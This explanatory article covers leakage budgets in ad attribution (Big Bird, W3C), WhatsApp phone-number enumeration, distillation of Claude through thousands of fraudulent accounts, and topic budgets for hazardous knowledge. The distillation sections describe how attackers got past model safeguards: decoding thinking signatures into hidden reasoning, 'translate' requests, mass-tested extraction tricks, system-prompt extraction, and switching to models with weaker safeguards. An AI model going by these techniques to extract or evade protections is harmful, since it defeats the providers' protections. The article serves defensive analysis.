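*Big Bird* remedies this with a global budget for each device and week that covers reports to all sites together. This budget already counts any influence that one site's result has on what another site sees. The paper proves that the total privacy loss stays within the budget, even if all the sites cooperate. It keeps the budgets for single sites too, but only to divide the total among them.

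A global budget has to be large enough for all the sites a person normally uses. The group calculates its size from three numbers for a typical device and period:

- N, the number of shops that request reports about ads the user has seen
- M, the number of sites on which those ads appeared
- n, the number of shops that ask about ads on any one of those sites

If a shop measures only its own sales, the global budget is the larger of N and n × M, multiplied by the budget for one site. With a site budget of 1, the group obtained these totals from real advertising data:

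| Share of devices whose normal use fits | Global ε |
|---|---|
| 50% | 2 |
| 80% | 4 |
| 85% | 8 |
| 90% | 12 |
| 99% | 32 |

At the chosen value of ε = 8, a querier who starts with a 1% belief in some fact about a user's week could raise that belief to 97%, compared with at most 2.7% at ε = 1. The guarantee that always holds is therefore weak, and the one that looks strong depends on conditions that don't hold in practice.

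*Big Bird* therefore recommends the global budget as the foundation for privacy. W3C accepts the proofs but still calls the site budgets the primary protection, with the global budget as a fallback against coordinated attacks. A browser maker that followed W3C could set a much higher global budget than one that followed *Big Bird*, since the budget would mainly serve to stop abuse. Both budgets also reset every week, so, like Apple's daily allowances, they don't limit how much can be learned over time about a lasting habit.

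### Using up other people's budget

Any site can draw on the global budget, so an attacker can exhaust it. Suppose someone registers eight domains and sets up a page that automatically sends each visitor through all of them. Each domain stores an ad, requests reports and uses its full budget of 1, so a single visit uses up the visitor's global budget of 8. When the visitor buys something from an honest shop later that week, the shop receives an empty report. If the page attracts many visitors, honest shops' ads will seem to have stopped working.

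These are Sybil domains, the web's version of the many accounts that one party can open with an AI company. They reveal nothing extra about the visitor, since the budget still protects privacy, but they harm the shops that can no longer measure their sales.

The group considered several simple defences. A cap on the number of requests would mostly restrict harmless ones, because many requests match no ad and use none of the budget. A cap on budget use per hour would stop the eight-domain trick, but not someone who used up the budget slowly through a page left open in the background. It would also hinder small shops that make most of their sales in a short burst. A cap on budget use per click would still let one popular site use up the budget over many clicks.

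Their solution relies on the way people normally come across ads and buy things. A user sees an ad on one site, later goes to another site and buys something there. Automatic redirects imitate this without the user doing anything. The browser therefore adds three limits:

- a quota on the privacy loss from ads on any one site
- a quota on the privacy loss from purchases at any one site
- a cap of two or three on the number of domains that can store ads or request reports as a result of one user action, such as a click

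Suppose a user sees ads for shoes on a news site in week 1 and on a blog in week 2, then buys the shoes in week 3. The shop and the advertising company it works with each request a report, and each report uses 0.1 units of budget for every week with a matching ad. The table shows the browser's ledger for week 1, using the paper's example values.

| Limit for week 1 | At the start | After the shop's report | After the advertising company's report |
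|---|---|---|---|
| The shop's own budget | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| The advertising company's own budget | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| Global budget | 4.0 | 3.9 | 3.8 |
| Quota for ads on the news site | 2.0 | 1.9 | 1.8 |
| Quota for purchases at the shop | 0.75 | 0.65 | 0.55 |

Week 2 is the same, except that the browser deducts from the blog's quota instead of the news site's. The browser deducts nothing for week 3 because that week contains no matching ad.

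If any of the limits that apply to a week is too low, the browser leaves that week out and charges none of those limits. It decides about each week separately. Otherwise, too many charges in week 1 could also block the report for week 2, and the missing data would reveal something about week 1.

The quotas make an attack harder. With a global budget of 8, a purchase quota of 1 and a cap of two domains per action, an attacker still needs eight domains that pose as shops, but using them all now takes at least four separate user actions, whereas one visit was enough before. Getting people to click repeatedly is harder than acquiring new domains, which are cheap.

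### The evaluation

The group tested this on CriteoPrivateAd, 30 days of real traffic from the advertising company Criteo. The published data covers 104 million ad views on 220,000 sites and includes purchases or similar actions at 10,000 other sites. Because the dataset contains only a sample of ad views, the group used Criteo's method to reconstruct a realistic mix of activity per device. This gave them 1.4 million devices, with a median of two ad views and four purchases each.

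They measured sales for 526 advertisers, with the noise set to produce an error of about 5%. They then added simulated attackers who controlled the ten busiest sites and 25 Sybil domains. Each attacker could draw on a visitor's budget at every real visit to those sites. A "random" attacker guessed which of its domains still had quota left on a device. An "omniscient" attacker always knew, so it never wasted a request. The table gives the median error in the honest advertisers' results.

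| System | No attack | Random attacker | Omniscient attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Budgets for single sites only | 5.2% | 5.2% | 5.2% |
| With a global budget but no quotas | 5.2% | About 48% | About 48% |
| With a global budget and quotas | 5.2% | 5.5% | 28.6% |

Without a global budget, attacks have no effect because there is nothing to use up, but there is also no limit on what sites can learn together. The quotas remove almost all the damage from the random attacker but are much less effective against the omniscient one, although no real attacker is likely to know the state of every device's ledger. A stricter cap of one domain per action kept the median error at or below 10% for both attackers, but it also stopped honest shops from using even a single redirect through another participating domain.

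Controlling more domains helped neither attacker much. Going from 5 to 100 domains raised the error from 5.2% to 6.4% for the random attacker, and the omniscient attacker gained nothing beyond 10 domains. The popularity of the sites mattered more. When the omniscient attacker controlled the sites ranked 41st to 50th instead of the ten busiest, the error fell from 29.0% to 10.9%.

The ad-site quota can also be set too low or too high. A quota of 0.5 blocked so many honest reports that the error rose to 14.0% even without an attack, while a quota of 5 let the random attacker push the error to 20.1%. The group set it to 2, and at that size the quotas did no measurable harm to honest advertisers.

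The data comes from one advertising company, and devices in normal use would probably receive requests from several. The budgets would then run out sooner, or browser makers would have to set them higher. The test also used a new budget every day, while the draft standard uses a new one every week. It used daily budgets because Criteo's device labels change daily.

The quotas cannot prevent some attacks. An advertising company that a shop has embedded in its pages could use up the shop's quota and shut out competing advertising companies. Fake purchases could distort the totals without drawing on anyone's budget. The quotas also depend on the browser recognizing deliberate clicks, so a page that tricks people into clicking can use more of the budget.

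### The draft standard

W3C published the first public draft of the standard, *Privacy-Preserving Attribution* (2025), in April 2025. People working on the standard then realized that Sybil domains could use up a shared limit, and its editors wanted this solved before they invited wider review. According to *Big Bird*, the draft has since adopted the paper's method for managing budgets and added a section on its two proofs. Two of the paper's authors also edit the standard, so the adoption is not an independent endorsement.

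The wider review had begun by August 2026. Digiday reports that Apple, Google, Microsoft and Mozilla have contributed to the work. The September 10, 2026 draft is a working document that W3C may change or drop, and its publication does not mean W3C endorses it. The *Big Bird* group has built its system into a Firefox prototype.

Don Marti, a consultant who once took part in the discussions, told Digiday that the design rewards fraud and favours search, social media and app-store advertising. He also expects it to encourage companies to collect more data, so that they can show ads to people who were about to buy anyway and take credit for the sale. A privacy budget can't prevent that, because it limits only what the browser reveals.

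The draft requires browsers to let users turn Attribution off. Sites can't tell who has done so, because the browser keeps sending them encrypted reports that add nothing to the results. For users who leave it on, each browser maker sets the size of the budgets.

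## WhatsApp contact lookup: a rate limit that did not hold

W3C's draft limits what many websites can learn about one device, but with a messaging service, the danger is that one querier can learn a little about each of billions of people.

A new WhatsApp user can let the app send the phone numbers in their address book to the company's servers, which reply with the ones that have accounts. Without this lookup, users would have to ask each friend whether they use WhatsApp. But the server can't distinguish a friend's number from one that a program made up, so any user can use the lookup to check whether any number has an account.

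The fact that a phone number has a WhatsApp account can be sensitive. In a country that bans WhatsApp, it can get the number's owner into trouble with the authorities. A long list of such numbers is also useful to spammers and phone scammers, because nearly all the numbers work.

### Earlier limits

In 2012, researchers checked 10 million US numbers on WhatsApp in less than two and a half hours. *All the Numbers are US* (Hagen, Weinert and colleagues, 2021) tested whether messaging services had become better at stopping such bulk lookups. Each service had a rate limit, but the team worked within it by using many accounts.

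| Service | Approximate limit per account | Accounts used | Days | US mobile numbers checked | Users found |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WhatsApp | 60,000 new numbers a day | 25 | 34 | 50 million (10%) | 5 million |
| Signal | 200,000 numbers a day | 100 | 25 | 506 million (all) | 2.5 million |
| Telegram | 5,000 numbers, then 100 a day | 20 | 20 | 100,000 | 908 |

WhatsApp had no apparent limit on the total number of lookups per account, and some of the test accounts checked over 2.8 million numbers. Signal ran an old and a new lookup system at the same time, each with its own limit, so someone using both could double their lookup rate. Telegram had the strictest limit but revealed the most. Even for a number without an account, it returned how many Telegram users had that number in their address books.

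After Hagen and colleagues reported their findings, Signal tightened its limits, and WhatsApp's owner, Facebook (now Meta), said it could detect such attacks much earlier. Telegram said it also stops lookups after 20 to 100 matches if an unusually large share of the numbers have accounts.

### The 2025 study

Gegenhuber, Frenzel and colleagues (2025), in *Hey there! You are using WhatsApp*, tried again on a far larger scale. They built their list of numbers to check from public rules on mobile number formats in 245 countries and territories. These rules allowed 646 billion numbers, mostly because Austria and Indonesia permit numbers of many lengths. The researchers cut the list to 63 billion by finding out which ranges were in use in those two countries.

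They then sent the numbers to WhatsApp's servers in large batches, using software that bypassed the official app. They expected WhatsApp to block them quickly and made no attempt to hide, sending all the queries from one university server with a published contact address. Each of their five sessions could check about 7,000 numbers a second, or 25 million an hour, which is about 10,000 times the daily rate per account that Hagen and colleagues had found to be safe from a ban. Together, the sessions could check over 100 million numbers an hour. Hagen's group had worked through the official app, so the older limit may never have applied to the method the Vienna researchers used.

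Between December 2024 and April 2025, the researchers found 3.5 billion accounts. WhatsApp did not stop them, apart from one temporary ban that they attribute to their own error.

Further queries about each account returned more than a yes:

- the number of linked devices, such as a tablet or a web browser
- the public keys that other people's phones use to encrypt messages to the account
- the profile picture, which was public for 57% of accounts
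- the short "about" text, which was public for 29%
- the times at which some of these had last changed

Android phones and iPhones number their keys differently, so the key numbers show which kind of phone someone has and, for many Android phones, roughly how old the installation is. Some people kept the same key when they changed their phone number, which links the old number to the new one. The researchers also downloaded 77 million public profile pictures from the North American number range. In a sample of 500,000, about two-thirds contained a recognizable face. Anyone with such a collection could build a search engine that finds a stranger's phone number from a photo.

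### Countries and old leaks

The lookups found 2.3 million accounts with Chinese numbers, 1.6 million with numbers from Myanmar and five with North Korean numbers, although all three countries banned WhatsApp. Iran had nearly 60 million, or two for every three inhabitants, two days before it lifted its ban. The counts alone are harmless, and the Iranian one mainly shows that the ban had failed. But whoever produces them has to collect the individual numbers, which a government could match with its own records of who owns each phone.

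The researchers also compared their results with a file of Facebook users' data that became public in 2021. Someone had scraped it from Facebook about two years earlier, and it links phone numbers to names and often to employers or birthdays. According to the paper's detailed analysis, 58% of the file's 488 million valid numbers had a WhatsApp account (the abstract puts the figure at nearly half). A scammer with this auxiliary information can use a yes from WhatsApp to confirm that an old record still leads to a working phone, which makes the same answer more useful than it would be without the file.

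### Disclosure and repair

The researchers needed almost a year to get Meta's attention. In September 2024, before they began checking numbers on a large scale, they reported that these parts of WhatsApp seemed to have little or no rate limiting. In March 2025 they explicitly reported the risk of enumeration, and Meta marked that report as a duplicate of the first. In April they reported that they had carried out a large-scale enumeration. Meta closed this report as "not applicable", and the researchers reopened it two days later, adding the speed they had reached. In July they could still carry out the enumeration from the same server.

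In late August the researchers sent Meta the paper, with a planned publication date of September 4. Meta asked for a delay and began working with them. The researchers retested the service and confirmed that the new protections were working by early October 2025. The paper came out in November.

Meta (2025) described the data as public information collected in a way that "exceeded our intended limits", and reported no evidence that anyone else had abused the method. It had already been working on some of the new protections. In the University of Vienna's announcement, a WhatsApp vice president also stressed that messages had remained encrypted and that the researchers had deleted the data.

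The lack of evidence of abuse is only mildly reassuring, since Meta had not reacted to months of queries from an easily identifiable server. Calling the data public misses the main problem, which is that nobody was supposed to have these details for 3.5 billion people at once, even though anyone who knew a person's number could look them up.

### Why a budget for each number fails

Each lookup leaks very little information. About 1 in 18 of the 63 billion candidate numbers had an account. If all candidates are equally likely to have one, a querier can guess "no account" before the lookup and be right 94% of the time. After the lookup, the querier is right 100% of the time, so the min-entropy leakage is 0.08 bits. Measured as mutual information, the leakage is about 0.3 bits per number, or about 20 billion bits over the whole list.

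An enumerator would never exhaust a budget attached to each number, because they need only one answer to learn whether a number has an account. But if someone's number is in 300 address books, WhatsApp has to answer at least 300 honest queries about it, so a budget strict enough to hinder an enumerator would hide that person from their friends.

A total for the whole service is no better. If 3.5 billion users each look up 200 contacts once, they make 700 billion lookups, and a full enumeration would add only 9%.

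An enumerator stands out by the number of different people it asks about, so the budget has to apply to each querier and count only new numbers. In DProvDB's terms, protection depends entirely on the row limit. WhatsApp now follows this approach by estimating how many different accounts each user has looked up and capping the total over the lifetime of the user's own account. Checking the same friends every day doesn't add to the total. The estimate uses a compact statistical summary, so WhatsApp doesn't need a full list of everyone a user has looked up. WhatsApp also uses the estimate in software designed to detect scrapers early.

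### How long a full enumeration takes

With a daily limit, the time needed is

days = candidate numbers / (accounts × new numbers per account per day)

The table applies this to all 63 billion candidates. The 2025 row treats each session as an account. The last row assumes a lifetime cap of 10,000 because Gegenhuber and colleagues do not give the size of WhatsApp's actual cap.

| Limit per account | 5 accounts | 100 accounts | 10,000 accounts |
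|---|---|---|---|
| 600 million a day (rate reached in 2025) | 21 days | 1 day | 15 minutes |
| 200,000 a day (Signal, earlier study) | 172 years | 8.6 years | 32 days |
| 60,000 a day (WhatsApp, earlier study) | 575 years | 29 years | 105 days |
| 5,000, then 100 a day (Telegram, earlier study) | 345,000 years | 17,000 years | 172 years |
| 10,000 in a lifetime | Stops at 50,000 numbers | Stops at 1 million | Stops at 100 million, or 0.16% |

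A daily limit of 60,000 lookups per account does little to stop someone with 10,000 accounts. Under the lifetime cap, waiting doesn't help, and a full enumeration needs 6.3 million accounts. Each account requires a phone number that can receive a confirmation code, so the attacker is limited by the cost of phone numbers rather than by time. That cost can be low, since Hagen and colleagues got their numbers from a free app.

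The number of accounts an enumerator needs depends on the size of the cap. Hagen and colleagues argued that private users have at most 10,000 contacts, and a cap at that level that counts every number checked would require 6.3 million accounts. Facebook told them that some businesses legitimately need 200,000 contacts, and a cap that high would require only 315,000 accounts. The number also depends on whether the cap counts numbers not registered with WhatsApp. If a cap of 10,000 counts only registered numbers, each account can check about 180,000 candidates before reaching it, and the enumerator needs 355,000 accounts.

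Few attackers need to check every phone number in the world. With each account checking 60,000 numbers a day, 25 accounts could cover every US mobile number in 11 months. Attackers could also start with the number ranges where WhatsApp is most popular. Hagen and colleagues calculated that the fifth of US numbers where it is most popular contains more than half of the US users. Someone with the phone numbers of 5,000 journalists needs only one account to check them, and no limit generous enough for ordinary address books would prevent that.

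A disadvantage of enumerating slowly is that the list goes out of date. Around 4% of US accounts disappeared each month during the 2025 study, compared with 2% in India and less than 1% in Belgium. At the US rate, half of a list is obsolete after 17 months, so an enumeration that takes 29 years never produces a current list.

### Comparing the remedies

To protect privacy, Signal did not store its users' address books, so its server couldn't tell whether a user was checking the same contacts again or new ones. This made it difficult to limit only new contacts, and Signal had to let everyone check a full address book of up to 50,000 numbers about four times a day.

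Hagen and colleagues proposed a way to refill this allowance more slowly. The server keeps its full list of users and a short list of those who have recently joined or left. A phone checks its contacts against the full list once, and after that only against the short one. The allowance for the full list can then refill over T days instead of a quarter of a day. If a share s of all numbers have accounts and a share c of the user list changes each day, one querier can find

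s × 50,000 / T + s × 50,000 × c × T / 0.25

users a day. The first part comes from the full list and the second from the short one. A longer T reduces the first but makes the short list longer, so the best value is T = √(0.25/c). With s = 0.5% and c = 0.1%, T is about 16 days and the querier finds about 32 users a day instead of 1,000. This is a large improvement at almost no cost to honest users, but it still only slows the querier down.

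Returning less data reduces leakage no matter how many accounts the querier has. Signal encrypts profile names and pictures with a key that a user's phone shares only with chosen contacts. WhatsApp no longer returns the time a user last changed their picture. It also limits how many public pictures and "about" texts one user can see over time, though business pictures are exempt.

WhatsApp could also hide whether a number is registered. Hagen and colleagues suggested a setting that makes users visible only to people in their own address book. An enumerator would then get the same answer for such a user as for an unused number. But an old friend whose number the user never saved couldn't find them either.

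Another option is to replace the phone number with something harder to guess. Gestión's *WhatsApp permitirá contactar a otros usuarios sin compartir el número de teléfono* (2026) reported in June that WhatsApp was about to introduce usernames gradually. Qureshi's *WhatsApp is Making it Harder for Strangers to Message You on iPhone* (2026) reports that WhatsApp has also tested six-character keys to go with them. If each character can be any of 26 letters or 10 digits, there are 2.2 billion possible keys for every username. But usernames and keys protect people from enumeration by phone number only if they can also turn off lookup by number.

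Private set intersection addresses a different problem, which is that the service can learn whom its users know. It is a cryptographic method that lets a phone and a server find the entries their lists share without showing each other the rest. Sending scrambled codes (hashes) instead of numbers, as Signal used to, doesn't achieve this, because there are so few possible phone numbers that Hagen and colleagues could reverse a code in a fraction of a second.

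Private set intersection doesn't stop enumeration, because an attacker can submit 50,000 invented numbers as an address book, learn which have accounts, and repeat this with another 50,000. It also makes enumeration harder to detect, because the server can no longer tell whether a user is looking up the same numbers or new ones. The server therefore can't count new numbers the way WhatsApp now does, and has to limit the size and number of requests instead.

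The method also requires each phone to download an encrypted copy of the user list, which Hagen and colleagues put at about 8 gigabytes for a service with 2 billion users. After the download, checking 1,000 contacts against 250 million entries takes about 3 seconds over Wi-Fi, according to a project page by TU Darmstadt, TU Graz, and the University of Würzburg.

| Remedy | Effect on enumeration | Who bears the cost |
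|---|---|---|
| Daily limit or slower refill | Slows it; the total has no limit | People who add many contacts at once |
| Lifetime cap on new numbers | Limits the total per account, but not for many accounts together | Businesses with very long contact lists |
| Returning less about each account | Reduces what every match reveals | People who want strangers to see their profile |
| Visibility to saved contacts only | Hides users who choose it | Acquaintances whom the user hasn't saved |
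| Private set intersection | None by itself; hides address books from the service | Everyone, through large downloads |

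## Language-model APIs: many accounts and informative answers

WhatsApp can pick out a scraper by counting the new phone numbers each user looks up. A company that sells access to a language model has no such count, because an honest customer's requests are nearly all new too. Customers often reach the model through an API, a connection that lets their software send requests and collect answers automatically, and the company typically sets a quota for each account. If the leakage from separate answers simply adds up, the most that one party can learn is

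accounts × answers per account × leakage per answer

A quota limits only the number of answers per account. A querier can get around it by using more accounts or by getting more information from each answer.

### Training on another model's answers

Distillation means training one model on the answers of another. A developer sends the stronger model a large set of questions, saves the answers, and adjusts the weaker model until it gives similar ones. AI companies routinely do this with their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions. A competitor can use the same method to copy abilities that took years to develop. The secret in this case is the model's skill, which leaks through the answers customers pay for.

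Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) accused three Chinese companies of doing this to its Claude models. It reported over 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. MiniMax accounted for over 13 million of the exchanges, Moonshot for over 3.4 million and DeepSeek for over 150,000.

Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China, so the quota for these companies was already zero. According to Anthropic, the companies reached Claude through proxy services, which resell access through large networks of accounts. One network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed the distillation requests with those of unrelated customers. When Anthropic banned one of these Sybil accounts, another took its place.

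The February figures average about 670 exchanges per account. Anthropic didn't say how long the accounts were active, but over a month that would be 22 a day. A programmer whose coding agent calls the model after every step can send more than that in an hour. Moonshot's accounts were much busier than the average, though. It used only "hundreds" of them, so they averaged between 3,400 and 34,000 exchanges each. A quota might have slowed Moonshot down until it found more accounts.

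Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) describes further campaigns by seven Chinese companies, some of them in enough detail to calculate daily rates.

| Campaign | Exchanges | Accounts | Period | Average per account per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moonshot, forwarding its own customers' requests | Almost 300,000 | 5,380 | 10 days | 6 |
| Xiaomi | Over 400,000 | Over 1,500 | 20 days | 13 |
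| Zhipu, extracting Claude's reasoning | 770,609 | 273 | 10 days | 280 |
| Alibaba, at its peak | Nearly 3 million | Over 3,500 | 1 day | 860 |

A quota of 100 requests a day would have forced Alibaba to use about 30,000 accounts to keep up its peak rate. The same quota would not have affected Moonshot or Xiaomi, and one low enough to stop Moonshot would make the service useless to most paying customers. A lifetime cap, which helped WhatsApp, fails here for the same reason. The provider would have to cut off each account permanently after 160 exchanges to make 16 million exchanges require 100,000 accounts.

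Anthropic attributes over 151 million exchanges between May and July 2026 to Alibaba, about nine times the February total for all three companies. Better detection may explain part of the increase.

Some leakage happens without fraudulent accounts. SenseTime, another of the seven, allegedly bought transcripts from data vendors, who had collected them from people using Claude through other companies' apps. The distillers also used stolen API keys, which draw on the quotas of legitimate customers. Moonshot's forwarded requests looked like ordinary use because they came from real people who thought they were using Moonshot's own model.

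### Denials and doubts

Outsiders can't easily check these figures. Anthropic bases its attributions on internet addresses, details attached to the requests and, in some cases, what other companies saw on their own systems. It also competes with the companies it accuses and uses the findings to argue for limits on chip exports to China.

OpenAI made similar accusations in a letter of February 12, 2026 to a committee of the US House of Representatives. The letter, quoted in Computer Weekly's *US artificial intelligence developers accuse Chinese firms of stealing their data*, describes Chinese companies using third-party routers and unauthorised resellers. In September, three US security agencies published *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (NSA, CISA and FBI, 2026), which named six companies and said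 the Chinese government was probably aware. At least one of the advisory's dates is wrong. It lists Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025, but Anthropic released that model in late September 2025.

China's Ministry of Commerce called the advisory baseless. In the translation in National Law Review's *China’s Commerce Ministry Rejects U.S. Accusations of “Industrial-Scale” AI Distillation* (2026), the ministry describes distillation as a neutral technique that American companies also use, and accuses Washington of double standards. Moonshot declined to comment, according to The Straits Times' *China says US accusations of AI theft are ‘groundless’*. WSVN's *China hits back at US claims of ‘malicious’ AI distillation* reports that DeepSeek, Alibaba and Z.ai (Zhipu's name outside China) did not immediately respond.

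The charge of double standards has some support in the West. Fortune (2026) set the February accusations beside Anthropic's $1.5 billion settlement with authors, who had accused it of downloading their books from pirate libraries to train its models. The settlement weakens the moral case against the campaigns, but it has no bearing on whether they took place.

It is also unclear how much the copying helped, which the AI newsletter Interconnects treats as the central question about the February charges. The number of exchanges doesn't show this, since a developer may discard most of what it collects or use it only for testing.

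The legal position is also uncertain. LawAI, a research institute, notes that trade secret law protects only information that its owner tries to keep secret, while anyone with an account can get ordinary answers. In its view, the strongest counterargument is that many coordinated accounts let a distiller learn more than an ordinary customer could. This is the legal version of the argument for a pooled leakage budget, because it treats the collection of answers as non-public even though each answer is public. LawAI adds that the case would be different if distillers could get a model's full hidden reasoning, which Anthropic says several of them did.

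### How much each answer reveals

The value of hidden reasoning points to the other weakness of quotas, which count a short refusal and a long, detailed answer as one query each. In *Bits Leaked per Query*, Kaneko and Baldwin (2025) tried to use how much each answer reveals to calculate how many queries an attack needs. One of their cases is the system prompt, the instructions that a developer gives a model and often wants to keep from users.

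They treat everything the attacker sees in one reply as a single signal and measure its mutual information with whatever the attacker is after. Their main result is

queries needed ≥ log₂(1/error) / bits per query

where "error" is the chance of failure that the attacker will accept. For an error of 1 in 1,000, the top line is about 10 bits. If each answer reveals 0.1 bits, the attacker needs at least 100 queries. If the company halves that to 0.05 bits, the attacker needs at least 200. Extra accounts don't reduce this number, because it counts the queries from all of them together. With a quota of 20 queries per account, halving the leakage means that the attacker needs ten accounts instead of five.

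This short formula isn't valid for every secret. One truthful answer to a yes-or-no question settles it with no error at all, while the formula would demand ten such answers for an error of 1 in 1,000. A longer version in the paper takes the size of the secret into account:

queries needed ≥ [(1 − error) × log₂ K − 1] / bits per query

Here K is the number of equally likely possibilities. The short formula follows from this one only if K is large enough, as it normally is for a hidden text. The longer formula is then also much stricter. If the system prompt could be any of 2¹⁰⁰ texts, an attacker who learns 0.1 bits per answer needs at least 990 queries. Halving the leakage to 0.05 bits still doubles this minimum, to about 1,980.

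Both calculations assume that "bits per query" stays the same. But an attacker may use earlier answers to find more revealing questions, so a company would have to base its calculation on the most that any answer could reveal, which is hard to know.

### Testing the bound

Kaneko and Baldwin tested three kinds of attack: recovering system prompts, getting a model to produce harmful text, and restoring material that developers had made a model forget. For system prompts, they wrote 20 requests for the hidden text and had software rewrite them repeatedly. An attempt succeeded when the model's output scored at least 0.80 on a standard measure of overlap with the real prompt. They allowed at most 2,000 queries.

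The number of queries depended heavily on what the attacker could see. With only the text of the answers, the attacks took about a thousand queries. They took about a hundred when the model also returned token probabilities, its estimates of how likely each possible next word or word fragment is. With the full reasoning visible, a few dozen were enough. This is probably because two refusals can look identical as text, while the probabilities or the reasoning show that the second attempt came closer to succeeding. These figures are rough, and elsewhere the paper estimates that showing both probabilities and reasoning reduces the number of queries by about a factor of ten.

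When the attack software used each answer to choose its next request, the number of queries it needed was almost exactly inversely proportional to the measured leakage. On a graph of queries against leakage with logarithmic scales, the theory predicts a slope of −1, and the seven models gave slopes between −1.03 and −0.97. When the software only paraphrased its requests without looking at the answers, it couldn't benefit from the extra information in them, so the attacks took far more queries and the slopes ranged from −0.32 to 0.26.

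The paper presents results for all seven models, but its description of the set-up lists two of them, GPT-4o mini and DeepSeek-R1, only under the harmful-text attack, so the evidence for system prompts is narrower than it appears. All the models date from 2024 or 2025. The paper's method also tends to underestimate leakage, so a company that relied on its figures would overestimate how many queries an attacker needs.

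### Hiding the reasoning

AI companies had already begun to show less of their models' reasoning. According to Interconnects, Google's Gemini models probably stopped showing users their reasoning because Google feared distillation. Claude now gives a summary of its reasoning instead of the original, which makes a saved transcript less useful for training.

But attackers can get the reasoning another way. A program that continues a conversation with Claude needs to refer to the earlier reasoning, so the API returns a code, called a thinking signature, that stands for it. According to Anthropic, Moonshot and DeepSeek saved these codes, opened new conversations and got Claude to turn the codes back into the full text. Another company asked Claude to "translate" its earlier reasoning into other languages. A third sent over 12,000 requests, each with a different trick, and then used the few that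 worked in a larger campaign. Attacks like this, in which the attacker learns from each attempt, did best in Kaneko and Baldwin's tests.

Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (October 12, 2026) reports "early evidence" that newer measures have cut the data that distillers collect by around 90 to 99%. The measures include tighter limits on moving reasoning between accounts and a two-stage filter for extraction attempts, according to The Tribune's *Anthropic strengthens defences against distillation attacks against Claude*. The reduction was measured in reasoning text, according to The Straits Times' *New safeguards sharply reduce AI distillation attacks*, so ordinary answers may be leaking as much as before. The results come from Anthropic's internal evaluations, and the company doesn't know how long the measures will hold, as Clubic's *Anthropic pense avoir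 trouvé comment protéger Claude de ses copieurs* notes.

Cutting Alibaba's 151 million exchanges by 90% would still leave about 15 million, nearly as many as the whole February total.

### Charging for what an answer reveals

A company could require more computation from customers for revealing answers instead of refusing to give them. Adam Dziedzic and colleagues proposed this in *Increasing the Cost of Model Extraction with Calibrated Proof of Work* (2022), for models that sort inputs such as images into categories. The customer's computer had to solve a puzzle before it could read an answer, and the puzzle was harder for queries that revealed more.

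Dziedzic and colleagues estimated the leakage with a method from differential privacy. Several models, each trained on a separate part of the data, vote on the answer. If the models agree, the answer depends little on any one part, so it reveals little and the puzzle is easy. Disagreement makes the puzzle harder. They reported that the puzzles could increase an attacker's computing effort up to 100 times, while ordinary users needed at most about twice as long.

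If the price depends only on the query, spreading queries over many accounts saves nothing, which is an advantage over a quota. But the method works by setting a high price on unusual queries. The requests that Moonshot forwarded were ordinary, so their price would have been low. It is also much harder to estimate how much a page of free text reveals than to do so for a choice among ten categories.

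Since September 24, 2026, Anthropic has charged for some requests that its filters block, even though the customer gets no answer, according to Clubic. This makes it expensive to try thousands of tricks to find the few that work, but it doesn't raise the price of a successful extraction.

Anthropic says its filter wrongly blocks less than 0.1% of legitimate use. If that rate applies to individual requests, a business that sends a million of them could have up to 1,000 blocked by mistake.

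### What each defence limits

| Defence | What it limits | What still gets through |
|---|---|---|
| Identity checks | The number of accounts one party can open | Stolen accounts, and transcripts collected from verified customers |
| Detection across accounts | How many answers a campaign gets before it loses its accounts | Campaigns that resemble ordinary use |
| Less informative answers | The leakage from each answer, whoever asks | A large number of answers |
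| Charges | How much a distiller can afford | Distillers with enough money or stolen payment cards |

Identity checks come closest to fixing the quota, which would work if each party had only one account. Anthropic asks for proof of identity when it sees signs of resale or use from an unsupported country, and bans accounts that don't provide it. Checking everyone would catch more resellers but would put off honest customers. It also wouldn't reveal that a verified company was passing on the answers it received.

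A company can detect a campaign by looking for patterns across accounts. In February Anthropic found DeepSeek's accounts partly through shared payment methods and coordinated timing, and it also looks for near-identical prompts from hundreds of accounts. The faster the company detects a campaign, the fewer answers the campaign can collect. Anthropic now bans some accounts within two hours of the start of a campaign, according to Clubic. At Alibaba's peak rate, two hours allows about 250,000 exchanges, more than the roughly 150,000 attributed to DeepSeek in February. Detection also requires the company to examine what its customers ask, whereas Signal avoided examining its users' address books.

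Making answers less informative is the only defence here that works against accounts nobody has identified. But customers pay for informative answers, so a company can safely remove only the information they don't need. Short answers can be valuable too. DeepSeek and Zhipu allegedly had Claude grade the output of other models. A grade from 1 to 10 carries at most 3.3 bits, yet a developer can use it directly to train a model.

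NSA, CISA and FBI suggest subtly altering the answers to suspected distillers. An attacker can learn from an open refusal which trick failed, as happened with query auditors, while an altered answer reveals less. But a customer whom the company wrongly suspects gets worse answers and may never find out. The agencies also report that the Chinese companies test the quality of what they collect so that they can notice such changes.

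All of these defences work within one company, but distillers use several. The agencies therefore recommend that AI companies, cloud providers and resellers compare their records. Zhipu's attempt to copy skills in computer security shows why this might help. It first tried Fable, Anthropic's most capable generally available model, and gave up when the safeguards spoiled the results. Anthropic then saw Zhipu's employees switch to an older Claude model and to another American company's best model, because they judged those models' safeguards to be weaker.

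## Hazardous knowledge in a language model: limits for a topic

Someone who wants to do harm may need to learn about only one subject, such as a particular weapon, whereas a distiller wants as much of a model's skill as it can get on any subject. AI companies train their models to refuse direct requests for dangerous knowledge and add filters that block forbidden answers. But researchers have found that people can assemble a harmful answer from replies that are each harmless. A topic budget would limit how much one party can learn about a dangerous subject in total, whatever mixture of questions it asks.

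### Judging a querier by what it comes to believe

*Breach By A Thousand Leaks* (Glukhov, Han et al., 2024) develops a theory of such limits and distinguishes security adversaries from inferential adversaries. A security adversary tries to make the model produce a forbidden output, so a filter that catches every such output defeats it. An inferential adversary wants the answer to a dangerous question and doesn't care whether any single reply contains it. It succeeds to the extent that the replies together make it more confident in that answer.

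Their measure is called impermissible information leakage. For a question with one dangerous answer, it is

leakage = p(after) × log₂ [ p(after) / p(before) ]

where p is the querier's belief in the dangerous answer before and after the replies. If several answers would be dangerous, their values are added together.

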